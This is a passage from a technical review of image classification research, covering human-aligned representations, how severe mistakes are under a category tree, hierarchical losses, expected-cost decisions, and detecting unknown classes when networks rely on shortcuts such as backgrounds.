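*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) / (exp(*S*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ/*τ*) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ/*τ*)),

where *S* is the similarity of two pictures and *τ* a constant that controls how decisive the answer is. If *τ* is 1 and a lion and a gazelle have a similarity of 2, while each has a similarity of 0 with a minivan, the minivan is the odd one out with a probability of 0.79. Other networks, the "students", learned to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights. Because they learn probabilities, they also learn where people are likely to be unsure.

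Muttenthaler and colleagues collected three kinds of new human judgements to test the students. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the networks agreed with the majority of people, from the lowest-scoring network to the highest.

| Pictures in the triplet | Before | After | One person with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 35–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| All from the same category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
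| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | 93–94 | 89 |

Some networks started close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so they captured almost nothing of how people relate broad categories. They also improved most on these broad comparisons. The best network hardly changed on pictures from the same category. Several scores are higher than the agreement among people, which is possible because a network that always gives the most popular answer matches the majority more often than a typical person does.

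The training pulled pictures from the same basic category much closer together, pulled those from the same superordinate category somewhat closer, and pushed different superordinate categories apart. Lizards moved towards the other animals. A flat classifier has little reason to make this change, because its loss treats all wrong answers alike. (The section "Does a category hierarchy make mistakes milder?" covers losses that do not.)

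The change also helped with ordinary classification. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of each network before and after the change. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 combinations of network and image collection and fell in eight. Every network improved on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Every network also improved on all four tasks from Santurkar and colleagues, and a standard transformer's accuracy on Entity-13 more than doubled.

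The gain on these four tasks calls for some caution, because the triplets and all the test pictures of "unseen" subclasses came from ImageNet. During the additional training, a network could have learned from the teacher that Dalmatians belong near poodles, even though the final classifier never saw a labelled Dalmatian. Some of the gain may also come from the teacher's general quality rather than from the human judgements. Checking this would take a second set of students, trained in the same way by a version of the teacher that had not been adjusted to match human judgements.

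## Does a category hierarchy make mistakes milder?

Training with a category tree usually brings the average mistake closer to the true class. But in the best-known experiments, much of that improvement came from additional mild mistakes, which lowered the average severity. Two recent studies found milder errors with no loss of accuracy, but neither clearly shows that the tree was the reason.

### Measuring severity by the lowest common ancestor

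The lowest common ancestor of two classes is the narrowest category in the tree that contains both. Its height is the number of steps from it down to its furthest leaf. The severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest common ancestor of the predicted class and the true class.

Suppose a small tree splits into furniture and big cats, with "sofa" under furniture and "cheetah" and "leopard" under big cats. Calling a cheetah a leopard has severity 1, because the category they share, big cats, is one step above them. Calling a cheetah a sofa has severity 2, because they share only the root, which is two steps up. A correct answer has severity 0.

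The severity scale is closer to logarithmic than linear. In a tree where every category splits in two, each additional level doubles the number of classes under the common ancestor. A mistake of severity 6 is therefore much more than twice as bad as one of severity 3, because its common ancestor covers eight times as many classes.

The organisers of the ImageNet contest had dropped this measure in 2012. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, took it up again after comparing well-known networks on ImageNet. The newer networks made far fewer mistakes than the older ones, but the mix of mild and severe mistakes had hardly changed. (Peychev and colleagues later did find some improvement in the mix.)

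### Putting the tree into the loss

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two changes to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Their hierarchical cross-entropy breaks the probability of a class into steps down the tree. If *C*₀ is the true class, *C*₁ its parent, and so on up to the root *C*ₕ, then

*p*(*C*₀) = *p*(*C*₀|*C*₁) × *p*(*C*₁|*C*₂) × … × *p*(*C*ₕ₋₁|*C*ₕ).

Each factor is the total probability of the classes under one category divided by the total under its parent, so any flat classifier's output is enough to calculate it. The loss gives each step its own weight:

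*L* = −Σₗ *λ*(*C*ₗ) log *p*(*C*ₗ|*C*ₗ₊₁), with *λ*(*C*) = exp(−*α* · depth of *C*).

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cheetah probabilities of 0.40 for "sofa", 0.35 for "cheetah" and 0.25 for "leopard". The big cats together have 0.60, and the cheetah has 0.35/0.60 = 0.58 of that. The ordinary loss is 1.05, of which 0.51 comes from the step to "big cat" and 0.54 from the step to "cheetah". With *α* = 0.5, the step to "big cat" has a weight of 0.61 and the step to "cheetah" has a weight of 0.37, so training emphasizes getting the broad category right. If *α* is zero, both weights are 1 and the loss is the ordinary one.

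The other method, soft labels, changes the target instead of the weights. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 on the true class and 0 on all others. Soft labels also give some of the target to related classes. For a true class *C*, the target for class *A* is

*y*(*A*) = exp(−*β* · *d*(*A*, *C*)) / Σ_B exp(−*β* · *d*(*B*, *C*)),

where *d* is the height of the lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the whole tree. In the small tree, *β* = 4 gives a cheetah photograph a target of 0.87 for "cheetah", 0.12 for "leopard" and 0.02 for "sofa". The network then minimises −Σ_A *y*(*A*) log *p*(*A*). A large *β* brings the target back to almost 1 and 0.

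Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. They trained it further on 608 ImageNet classes, arranged in a WordNet tree of height 13, and on iNaturalist, which has 1,010 kinds of organism arranged in a biological tree. "Severity per image" counts correct answers as zero.

| Collection and training | Wrong answers (%) | Severity per mistake | Severity per image |
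|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, ordinary loss | 31.6 | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, *α* = 0.2 | 32.3 | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, *α* = 0.5 | 37.2 | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, *β* = 30 | 31.7 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, *β* = 5 | 37.3 | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist, ordinary loss | 44.0 | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, *α* = 0.1 | 44.0 | 2.33 | 1.03 |
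| Hierarchical cross-entropy, *α* = 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Soft labels, *β* = 30 | 44.0 | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels, *β* = 10 | 55.5 | 2.10 | 1.16 |

The strong settings made the average mistake 5 to 14 per cent milder but lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. This drop is unsurprising given the formulas. With *α* = 0.5 and a path of 13 steps, the last step has about one four-hundredth of the weight of the first, so training does little to teach the network the difference between two similar breeds. With *β* = 5 and 608 classes, the small shares for all the wrong classes add up, and the true class gets at most 20 per cent of the target.

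### How extra mistakes can lower the average

Average severity per mistake is a poor measure for comparing classifiers that make different numbers of mistakes. Suppose one classifier makes ten mistakes on 100 images, each of severity 3, so its average is 3.0. A second classifier makes the same ten mistakes and ten more of severity 1. Its average is better, at (30 + 10) / 20 = 2.0, even though it does worse on ten images and better on none. Average severity over all 100 images ranks the two correctly, at 0.30 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

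Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found that this happens in practice. They counted the mistakes at each level of severity and found that networks trained with strong soft labels or hierarchical cross-entropy made about as many severe mistakes as an ordinary network, but many more mild ones. The table above fits their account. For the ImageNet classes, severity per mistake falls from 6.97 to 6.58 with *α* = 0.5, while severity per image rises from 2.20 to 2.45.

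The mild settings on iNaturalist slightly lowered severity per image without reducing accuracy, but this gain disappeared when Karthik and colleagues trained on images they had not shrunk beforehand. Accuracy with the ordinary loss rose to 59.6 per cent, with a severity per image of 0.96, while soft labels with *β* = 30 reached 58.2 per cent accuracy and a severity of 0.98.

Severity per image depends so much on the number of mistakes that it ranks classifiers in almost the same order as accuracy does, which is why the contest organisers stopped using it. Counting the mistakes at each severity is more informative, as is comparing classifiers that make the same number of mistakes.

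### Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost

The tree can also come in after training. An ordinary classifier answers with its most probable class, but Karthik and colleagues revived an older rule that picks the class with the lowest expected cost. If *D*ₖⱼ is the severity of answering *k* when the truth is *j*, the rule chooses the *k* with the smallest

*R*(*k*) = Σⱼ *D*ₖⱼ *p*ⱼ.

With the probabilities from the cheetah photograph, the calculation is as follows.

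| Answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Sofa (0.40) | 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.20 |
| Cheetah (0.35) | 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05 |
| Leopard (0.25) | 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.15 |

The answer changes from "sofa" to "cheetah". "Sofa" is the most probable single class, but the object is more likely to be some kind of big cat than a sofa, and "cheetah" is a mild mistake if the object is a leopard.

If the photograph shows a sofa, the rule has replaced a correct answer with a mistake of severity 2. Among 100 photographs with these probabilities, the expected counts are 40 sofas, 35 cheetahs and 25 leopards. The rule lowers the number of correct answers from 40 to 35 and the total severity from 120 to 105. It therefore also trades accuracy for milder mistakes, but it lowers severity per image too.

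That benefit depends on correct probabilities. If 50 of the 100 photographs showed sofas, and the cats kept their proportions, answering "sofa" every time would give a total severity of 100, and answering "cheetah" about 121. In this example, the rule increases total severity once sofas make up more than about 44 per cent of the photographs.

Karthik and colleagues therefore measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. On the ImageNet classes it was 1.6 per cent for ordinary training and 59 per cent for soft labels with *β* = 5. Most of that 59 per cent must come from too little confidence, because a network that is right about 63 per cent of the time, as this one was in Bertinetto and colleagues' test, can be overconfident by at most 37 points. Soft labels train the network to keep its confidence low even when the picture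 is clear. Rescaling the soft-label network's scores after training cut its error to 10.9 per cent, still far above the ordinary network's. Hierarchical cross-entropy raised the error much less, to 4.0 per cent at *α* = 0.5.

The expected-cost rule seldom changes an answer. Karthik and colleagues proved that, for any tree, it keeps the most probable class whenever that class has a probability above 0.5. Suppose class *i* has probability *p*, and its lowest shared ancestor with a rival class has height *h*. Choosing the rival instead of *i* adds *h* to the cost if *i* is correct, and reduces the cost by at most *h* if another class under that ancestor is correct. If the correct class is outside that ancestor, both answers have the same cost. The rival therefore cannot have the lower expected cost if *p* is above 0.5. Modern networks are often that confident, and in the experiments the rule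 only marginally reduced the severity of mistakes in the first answer.

The rule improved the list of runners-up much more. Karthik and colleagues averaged the severity of the top 5 or top 20 classes and found that the rule clearly outperformed all the methods that use the tree in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a good score on this measure shows only that the list follows the tree, not that the alternatives are sensible. If a network gives "whippet" a probability of 99 per cent, the rule fills the next places with whatever is near "whippet" in the tree, regardless of what else the picture resembles. The rule also greatly improved this measure when the researchers shuffled the classes at random over the tree.

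### Two comparisons with the same number of mistakes

Diatoms are single-celled algae with patterned silica shells. Ke (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification*, compared two networks on 219 test images from 82 species. The flat network had one output for each species. The hierarchical network had separate outputs for class, order, family, genus and species, and each level received the probabilities from the levels above. Once the hierarchical network had predicted a genus, it could only predict a species within that genus.

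The two networks each identified 152 species correctly and made 67 mistakes, so the fault in the average cannot affect the comparison. The table gives the narrowest category that contains both the predicted and the true species.

| Narrowest shared category | Hierarchical network | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
| Genus | 62 | 45 |
| Family | 0 | 1 |
| Order | 2 | 3 |
| Class | 2 | 15 |
| None of these | 1 | 3 |

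When the hierarchical network got the species wrong, its prediction was in the right genus 92.5 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for the flat network. The average severity of its mistakes was 1.21, against 1.96 for the flat network. A biologist can spot and correct a wrong species in the right genus much more easily than a species from another order.

But the hierarchical network had extra training. Ke trained it in stages, starting with 3,522 images labelled only by class and adding one level at a time, with each stage continuing from the previous stage's weights. Ke describes no such stages for the flat network. Ke also split each stage's images at random into training and test sets, and does not mention keeping the final test images out of the earlier training sets. If the splits were independent, the hierarchical network had already trained on about 70 per cent of its final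 test images, labelled with the correct genus. That alone could explain why it rarely got the genus wrong. The tie in accuracy is also slightly uncertain, because an appendix gives the flat network's accuracy as 67.9 per cent instead of 69.4.

Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H2EDL*, tested a different kind of hierarchical classifier on photographs of aircraft and on magnified images of skin lesions. It makes a small decision at every fork in the tree and multiplies the probabilities along the path. At a fork with *K* branches, the network produces an amount of evidence *e*ₖ, zero or more, for each branch. In the standard version,

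*p*ₖ = (*e*ₖ + 1) / *S* and *u* = *K* / *S*, where *S* = Σₖ (*e*ₖ + 1).

The number *u* is high when there is little evidence for any branch. With three branches and no evidence, each branch has a probability of 1/3 and *u* is 1. With 30 units of evidence for each branch, the probabilities are still 1/3, but *u* is only 0.03. An ordinary softmax gives the same output in both cases. The tree also shows at which level evidence becomes scarce. For example, a network may have plenty of evidence that an aircraft is a Boeing but very little about which variant of the 737 it is.

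When this network named the wrong aircraft variant, it still got the manufacturer right 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 38.9 per cent for an ordinary flat network. The two networks' accuracy on the 100 variants was statistically the same. Liu and Zhuang found a smaller effect in the same direction on the skin images, where 30.0 per cent of the new network's errors were still in the right diagnostic group one level below the top.

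They compared mistake severity only against a flat softmax network, so this result could come from the tree or from the evidence. Their other results on skin images include all four combinations. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy of each class, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, level 2 of 4 | Balanced accuracy, level 3 of 4 | Balanced accuracy, 40 diagnoses | Calibration error, 40 diagnoses |
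|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, softmax | 55.5 | 45.1 | 32.9 | 31.4 |
| Tree, softmax | 55.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| Flat, evidence | 57.7 | 46.6 | 29.3 | 14.9 |
| Tree, evidence (H2EDL) | 59.3 | 48.1 | 32.1 | 16.4 |

Adding the category tree to a softmax network changed almost nothing. Replacing the softmax output with an evidence-based one halved the calibration error, with or without the tree. Using both gave the best accuracy at the two middle levels, but the lead over the evidence network without the tree was smaller than the variation between that network's runs. Most of the benefit on the skin images therefore seems to come from the evidence-based output.

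The tree helped more clearly when labels were incomplete. A hospital archive may record that a lesion is melanocytic without giving its subtype. H2EDL can learn the upper decisions from such an image and skip the lower ones. When Liu and Zhuang removed the detailed diagnosis from three quarters of the training images, H2EDL's balanced accuracy at the top level fell by only 0.4 points. A flat network that spread the target evenly over all possible subtypes lost 3.7 points. On the 40 diagnoses, however, a flat network that discarded the incomplete images did about as well as H2EDL (52.0 per cent accuracy for the flat network, 51.2 for H2EDL).

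Researchers disagree about whether training at several levels reduces accuracy on narrow classes. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports that applying cross-entropy at every level reduces it, and instead penalises disagreement between the classifiers for different levels. Ke used a separate loss for each level and saw no such reduction, but the diatom collection is small and the earlier stages may have compensated for any harm.

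### Do answers at different levels agree?

A classifier is consistent if its broad answer contains its narrow one. A flat classifier can compute a broad category's probability by adding up those of its narrow classes, but this does not guarantee consistency. In the example with the sofa and the cats, the most probable class is "sofa", but the most probable broad category is "big cat", with 0.60. Both answers follow correctly from the same probabilities. Liu and Zhuang found that their aircraft classifier's answers agreed at all levels for about 93 per cent of the images.

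Predicting from the top down, as Ke's network does, makes the levels agree, but a wrong genus then rules out the right species. When each level was predicted independently, the network's species accuracy fell from 69.4 to 42.0 per cent. Training had only compared species within the correct genus, so the network's scores for species from different genera were probably not comparable.

Vision-language models such as CLIP have no built-in tree. Given a list of breeds and then a list of broad animal names, CLIP can choose "whippet" from the first and "cat" from the second for the same image. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) tested whether including the hierarchy in CLIP's text prompts helps. They replaced each class name with a phrase of the form "A, which is a type of B, which is a type of C". Accuracy improved on ImageNet and on all the altered test sets they tried. Listing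 the same broader names without stating the relation, or stating it with broader names drawn at random from the tree, did not work as well. CLIP's text encoder can therefore make some use of a correct hierarchy. The test measured accuracy but not whether CLIP's answers at different levels agree.

### Predicting accuracy under changed conditions

Shi and colleagues mainly asked whether the severity of a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs predicts how well it classifies unusual ones. They reasoned that a network that recognises ostriches by their long legs and neck will probably confuse them with flamingos or cranes, which are close to ostriches in the category hierarchy. A network that uses the surrounding grass as a shortcut may misclassify them as lions. Severe mistakes on ordinary images would then be a sign that the classifier relies on features that fail on other images.

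They collected 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet labels and 39 trained with text, and measured the average severity of each model's mistakes on ImageNet. They based severity on the information content of categories instead of height, so the values are not comparable with those above. Then they tested how well this average predicted accuracy on five other image sets. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in accuracy between models that each measure accounts for.

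| Test images | Predicted from accuracy on ImageNet | Predicted from severity on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2, new photographs much like ImageNet's | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, toys and similar | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled ResNet-50s | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and places | 0.27 | 0.92 |

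Severity predicted accuracy much better than ImageNet accuracy did on the four sets that differ most from ImageNet, mainly because the two families of models differ. Within each family, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on most of the other sets well. It failed across the two families combined, because models trained with text tend to do worse on ImageNet and better on the unusual images. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 73.3 per cent on ImageNet and 31.6 per cent on ObjectNet, while CLIP's version scored 57.9 and 39.8 per cent. The mistakes of CLIP's version were also milder, with an average severity of 6.33 against 6.54.

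This average again covers only the mistakes. Counting correct answers as zero gives an average of about 1.75 per image for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.66 for CLIP, so CLIP's errors on ImageNet were worse in total. CLIP also never learned ImageNet's boundaries between neighbouring classes. If it therefore makes many extra mistakes between closely related classes, its average would fall for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. The measure may still help in choosing between models, but a correlation across two such different model families does not show that milder mistakes come from better features.

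Measuring the severity of mistakes also won't reveal every shortcut, because some shortcuts cause mild mistakes. A network that recognises mammals by their fur will mostly confuse them with other mammals, and one that relies on water will often confuse one waterbird with another.

Shi and colleagues then tried to improve classifiers with the tree. They froze six trained networks and trained a new final layer for each, using soft labels in addition to the ordinary loss. They then averaged each new layer's weights with those of a layer trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose by up to 0.3 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 1.0 to 1.9 points for five of the networks and by 6.0 for ResNet-50. These gains are modest, but the method avoided the loss of accuracy that strong soft labels had caused in Bertinetto and colleagues' experiments.

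### Is WordNet the right tree?

A tree can make mistakes usefully milder only if its distances match the differences that matter. WordNet's distances sometimes don't match visual similarity, as with umbrellas and roofs. Shi and colleagues checked how much their result depends on WordNet by building 75 other trees. For each tree, they averaged a model's feature vectors within each class and used these averages to group the classes into 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 clusters. Mistake severity measured with these trees also predicted accuracy on the unusual images, though somewhat less well. On ImageNet-R, the average correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for WordNet.

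The details of WordNet are therefore not essential, but these trees are not arbitrary, since they group classes by their similarity in a trained network. The main paper does not report this correlation for a random tree. If severity measured in a random tree predicted accuracy equally well, the relations between classes could not explain the correlation.

Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks with a randomly shuffled version of the iNaturalist tree. With both of their losses, the networks were then much worse at keeping mistakes close to the true class, even when closeness was measured in the shuffled tree. Evidently, a network can learn to keep its mistakes among related classes only if those classes share visible features. Surprisingly, in several settings the networks trained with the shuffled tree were more accurate than those trained with the real one. Bertinetto and colleagues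 suggest that a realistic tree stops a network from using accidental correlations that raise its score. For soft labels, a simpler explanation may be that a shuffled tree spreads part of the target over unrelated classes, which leaves the network free to separate classes that look alike. Karthik and colleagues, who also shuffled the classes, report that training with an unreliable tree can lead to more mistakes, so the effect of a shuffled tree on accuracy is unclear.

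The right distances also depend on the purpose. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, give the example of a house cat. For work with DNA, calling it a jaguar is a smaller error than calling it a dog. For a trail camera that alerts animal control, calling it a jaguar is probably worse. They propose scores with adjustable weights on the branches of the tree, where the weights on every path from the root to a leaf add up to 1. One of their scores is

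(*r* − *q* + 2) / 3,

where *r* is the total weight of the branches that the paths to the true and predicted classes share, and *q* the total weight of those they do not share. In the small tree of cats and sofas, a cheetah called a leopard scores 0.9 if the upper branches weigh 0.9 and the lower ones 0.1. With the weights reversed, the same mistake scores 0.1.

The weights can also change which classifier looks better. Lanus and colleagues compared hypothetical classifiers, including a cautious one that tends to give a broader category than the true one and an aggressive one that tends to give a narrower or neighbouring category. On one version of the score, the cautious classifier got 0.96 and the aggressive one 0.98 when most of the weight was near the root of the tree, but 0.89 and 0.74 when most of it was near the leaves. On another version, the same leaf-heavy weights gave 0.77 to a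 classifier that was always badly wrong and only 0.62 to the cautious one. A published severity score therefore means little without its tree and weights.

Tree distance is also the same in both directions, although missing a melanoma is much worse than sending a patient with a harmless mole for a check. The expected-cost rule does not need a tree, because it works with any table of costs. Suppose a network gives "harmless mole" a probability of 0.9 and "melanoma" 0.1, a missed melanoma has a cost of 20, and a false alarm has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for answering "harmless mole" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for answering "melanoma", so the rule chooses "melanoma". With tree distances it would choose "harmless mole", because an answer with a probability above a half then always has the lowest expected cost.

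## Why do surface features hide objects of unknown classes?

A classifier can only answer with classes from its list, so it gives an object of any other class a wrong name. This does little harm if the classifier's confidence is low, because a program can then pass the picture to a person. But when a surface feature is enough to tell the known classes apart, the classifier can confidently misname an unknown object that shares that feature with a known class. The evidence for this is fairly good for backgrounds and weaker for texture.

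### A second furry animal

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) imagine an image collection in which only one kind of animal is furry. A network can classify that animal by its fur rather than its shape and still do well on test pictures from the same collection. If it then receives a picture of another furry animal with a different shape, nothing in the network's features marks the animal as new.

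Suppose the classes are cat, frog and ship, and fur adds 6 points to the score for "cat", while "frog" gets 1 point and "ship" 0. The softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.99 for "cat". A rabbit also has fur, so it gets the same 0.99, and no threshold can separate the two animals. If a different network instead gives "cat" 3 points for fur and 3 for a cat's shape, a cat still gets 0.99. A rabbit gets only the 3 points for fur, so its probability of "cat" drops to 0.84, and a threshold of 0.9 would separate it from the cat.

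The chinchilla that Vasudevan and colleagues' network called a hamster may be a real case of an unknown animal hidden by a shared feature.

### Scoring a detector

An image of an object whose class was not in the training set is a semantic anomaly. The simplest way to detect one is to use the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the network's top answer:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ(*x*).

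The detector flags an image if *s* is below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold catches more unknown objects but also flags more known ones.

Two common measures cover all thresholds at once. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known image has a higher score than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5, or 50 per cent. Average precision depends on two shares. Precision *P* is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall *R* is the share of unknown images that the detector has flagged. As the threshold rises step by step,

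average precision = Σₖ *P*ₖ (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁).

Suppose a detector sorts ten images from lowest to highest confidence, and the two unknown ones come first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first position and 2/4 at the fourth, so average precision is the mean of the two, 0.75. The unknown image has the lower confidence in 14 of the 16 pairs of one unknown and one known image, so the AUROC is 0.875.

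If there were ten times as many known images with the same spread of scores, the second unknown image would drop to 22nd place, where precision is only 2/22. Average precision would fall to 0.55, but AUROC would still be 0.875. A biologist searching thousands of pictures of familiar animals for a new species can therefore get a high AUROC even when most of the flagged pictures show familiar species. Ahmed and Courville reported only average precision for this reason. A random detector's average precision roughly equals the share of unknown images, so results are comparable only when that share is the same.

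Many studies also report FPR95, the share of unknown images that pass when the threshold lets 95 per cent of known images through. A lower FPR95 is better.

### New content and new style

Images can differ from the training data in content, when they show a new class of object (semantic shift), or in style, when known objects look different because of the lighting, camera or medium (covariate shift). Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should flag new content and tolerate new style. *COOkeD* (2025) applies the same rule, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to name known objects in a new style.

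What counts as content depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but a program that recognises objects should simply recognise the bed.

The standard tests of 2019 mixed differences in content with differences in style, because researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and took the unknown images from other collections. Ahmed and Courville showed that these tests could be very easy. They fitted a simple statistical model to the pixel values in each colour channel, with no information about objects, and its average precision was between 97 and almost 100 per cent on four of five such tests. When the unknown images came from a left-out class of CIFAR-10 itself, the same model scored 11 per cent, which is close to chance.

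### Leaving out one class at a time

They recommended that harder test. They trained a network on nine of the ten classes, tested whether it could detect the tenth, and repeated this for every class. One test image in ten came from the held-out class, so chance was about 10 per cent. The table gives averages over the ten classes, in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy on known classes | Average precision with MSP |
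|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.03 | 34.92 |
| With image centres masked | 96.27 | 34.41 |
| With a rotation task added | 96.83 | 40.22 |

In the rotation task, the network also had to predict how far a picture had been turned. The two tasks shared every layer except the last, and training minimised

*L* = *L*_class + *λL*_rotation,

where *λ* sets the weight of the extra task. Ahmed and Courville hoped that this would encourage features that describe whole objects. The gain was very uneven. For left-out cats, average precision rose from 38.1 to 53.1 per cent, but for left-out cars only from 14.1 to 17.4, perhaps because trucks were still among the known classes.

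Masking a random square near the centre of each training picture raised accuracy slightly but did not improve detection. Ahmed and Courville interpret the half-point drop in detection as a sign of poorer features, but the drop is smaller than the variation between runs. The result still shows that higher accuracy does not always bring better detection.

They also tested groups of closely related ImageNet classes (twelve hounds, ten cars, nine snakes, six spiders and six fungi), leaving out one class at a time. The rotation task raised average precision by only 0.1 to 1.7 points. For hounds, precision rose from 23.9 to 24.7 per cent (chance was 8.3 per cent). Another extra task, predicting the encoding of one part of a picture from the parts above it, added between 0.3 and 2.9 points.

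All these gains came from an auxiliary task, not from a category hierarchy. The researchers used ImageNet's tree to choose the five groups, but no network learned from it. (The section "Does a category hierarchy help to detect unknown classes?" covers detectors that do use a tree.) The researchers also did not measure how much their networks relied on texture, with or without the rotation task. The task could have helped for other reasons, and it does not clearly discourage shortcuts, since sky at the top and grass at the bottom also show which way up a picture is. The furry animal example therefore illustrates how detection could fail, but it is not an experimental finding.

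Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) later examined a similar case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, so cats were the only furry class, and tested whether a detector could recognise dogs as unknown. The features of cats and dogs overlapped so much that the detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. This supports the argument that a network need not learn to separate a known class from one it has never seen. But cats and dogs both also have four legs and are often photographed in living rooms, so the result does not show that fur caused the overlap.

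### Familiar backgrounds

The evidence is more direct when the shared feature is the background. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained ResNet-18s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the birds appeared on matching backgrounds. They tested the networks on photographs of water and land without the birds, such as one of a boat on water. The networks classified 93.9 per cent of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7 per cent of the land scenes as landbirds.

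To detect unknown images, they used the energy score, the logarithm of Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ), where *z*ₖ is the score of class *k*. When the background matched the label in 50 per cent of the training pictures, 60 per cent of the water and land scenes passed as known (FPR95). When it matched in 90 per cent, 74 per cent passed, but this difference is uncertain because results varied by about 12 points between runs. At 50 per cent the background does not predict the label, so much of the difficulty must have another cause, perhaps the scenes' resemblance to the training pictures. Detection worsened more clearly for photographs with unrelated backgrounds. In one such set, the share that passed rose from 20 to 57 per cent.

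Ming and colleagues also compared detectors, using networks trained on images of which 70 per cent had matching backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of images from unknown classes that each detector classified as known.

| Detector | Familiar backgrounds | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7 | 47.5 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4 | 0.8 |
| Gram matrices | 58.3 | 0.7 |

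The last two use the network's features instead of its final scores. If *f* is an image's feature vector, *μ*_c the average vector of class *c*, and *Σ* a matrix that describes how features normally vary within a class, the Mahalanobis detector calculates

*D* = min_c (*f* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*_c).

A difference counts for less in directions where features already vary a lot. Both feature-based detectors caught almost all the unrelated images but missed most scenes with familiar backgrounds.

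Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to improve the class averages themselves. If most dogs in a collection are on grass and most wolves are in snow, the average dog vector partly represents grass, so a cat on grass is close to it. Their method finds the class average nearest to each training image. Dogs nearest to the wolf average, probably because of the snow, get a separate average. The method then reassigns each dog to the nearest dog average and recalculates the averages. A new image's score is its distance from the nearest average of any class.

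The method needs no background labels. Over five collections, it beat the second-best method by an average of 4.7 per cent on AUROC and 9.3 per cent on FPR95. But the average for ordinary dogs still contains grass, so some of the gain may come from known animals in unusual places, which are now closer to an average and less likely to look unknown.

Another option is to break the link between object and background during training. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BackMix* with 12 known and 6 unknown classes, using MSP as the detector. The figures are percentages.

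| Training pictures | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | AUROC, ordinary photographs | AUROC, known objects on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 80.1 | 67.2 | 59.0 |
| Objects pasted onto random backgrounds | 76.4 | 69.5 | 83.6 |

The 83.6 is probably too high. In that test, the known objects were in pasted pictures, like those used in training, while the unknown objects were in untouched photographs, so signs of editing could have helped the detector tell them apart. On ordinary photographs, the gain was only 2.3 points, and the network lost some accuracy.

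Unusual backgrounds can also make known objects look unknown. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured the confidence of CLIP-type encoders by the gap between the two highest class scores. With two classes, this ranks images in the same order as MSP. When they set one threshold to accept about 80 per cent of the Waterbirds images, the combination of bird and background with the lowest acceptance rate fell 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Swapping the backgrounds confirmed that they affected confidence.

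Using the highest score instead of the gap reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but it raised the error rate among accepted pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, so neither score is always safer.

### Do detectors respond to content or style?

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to test detectors on new content with as little change of style as possible. They took unknown classes from the full ImageNet collection, removed every class that contains or falls under one of the usual 1,000, and spent about 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. The dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

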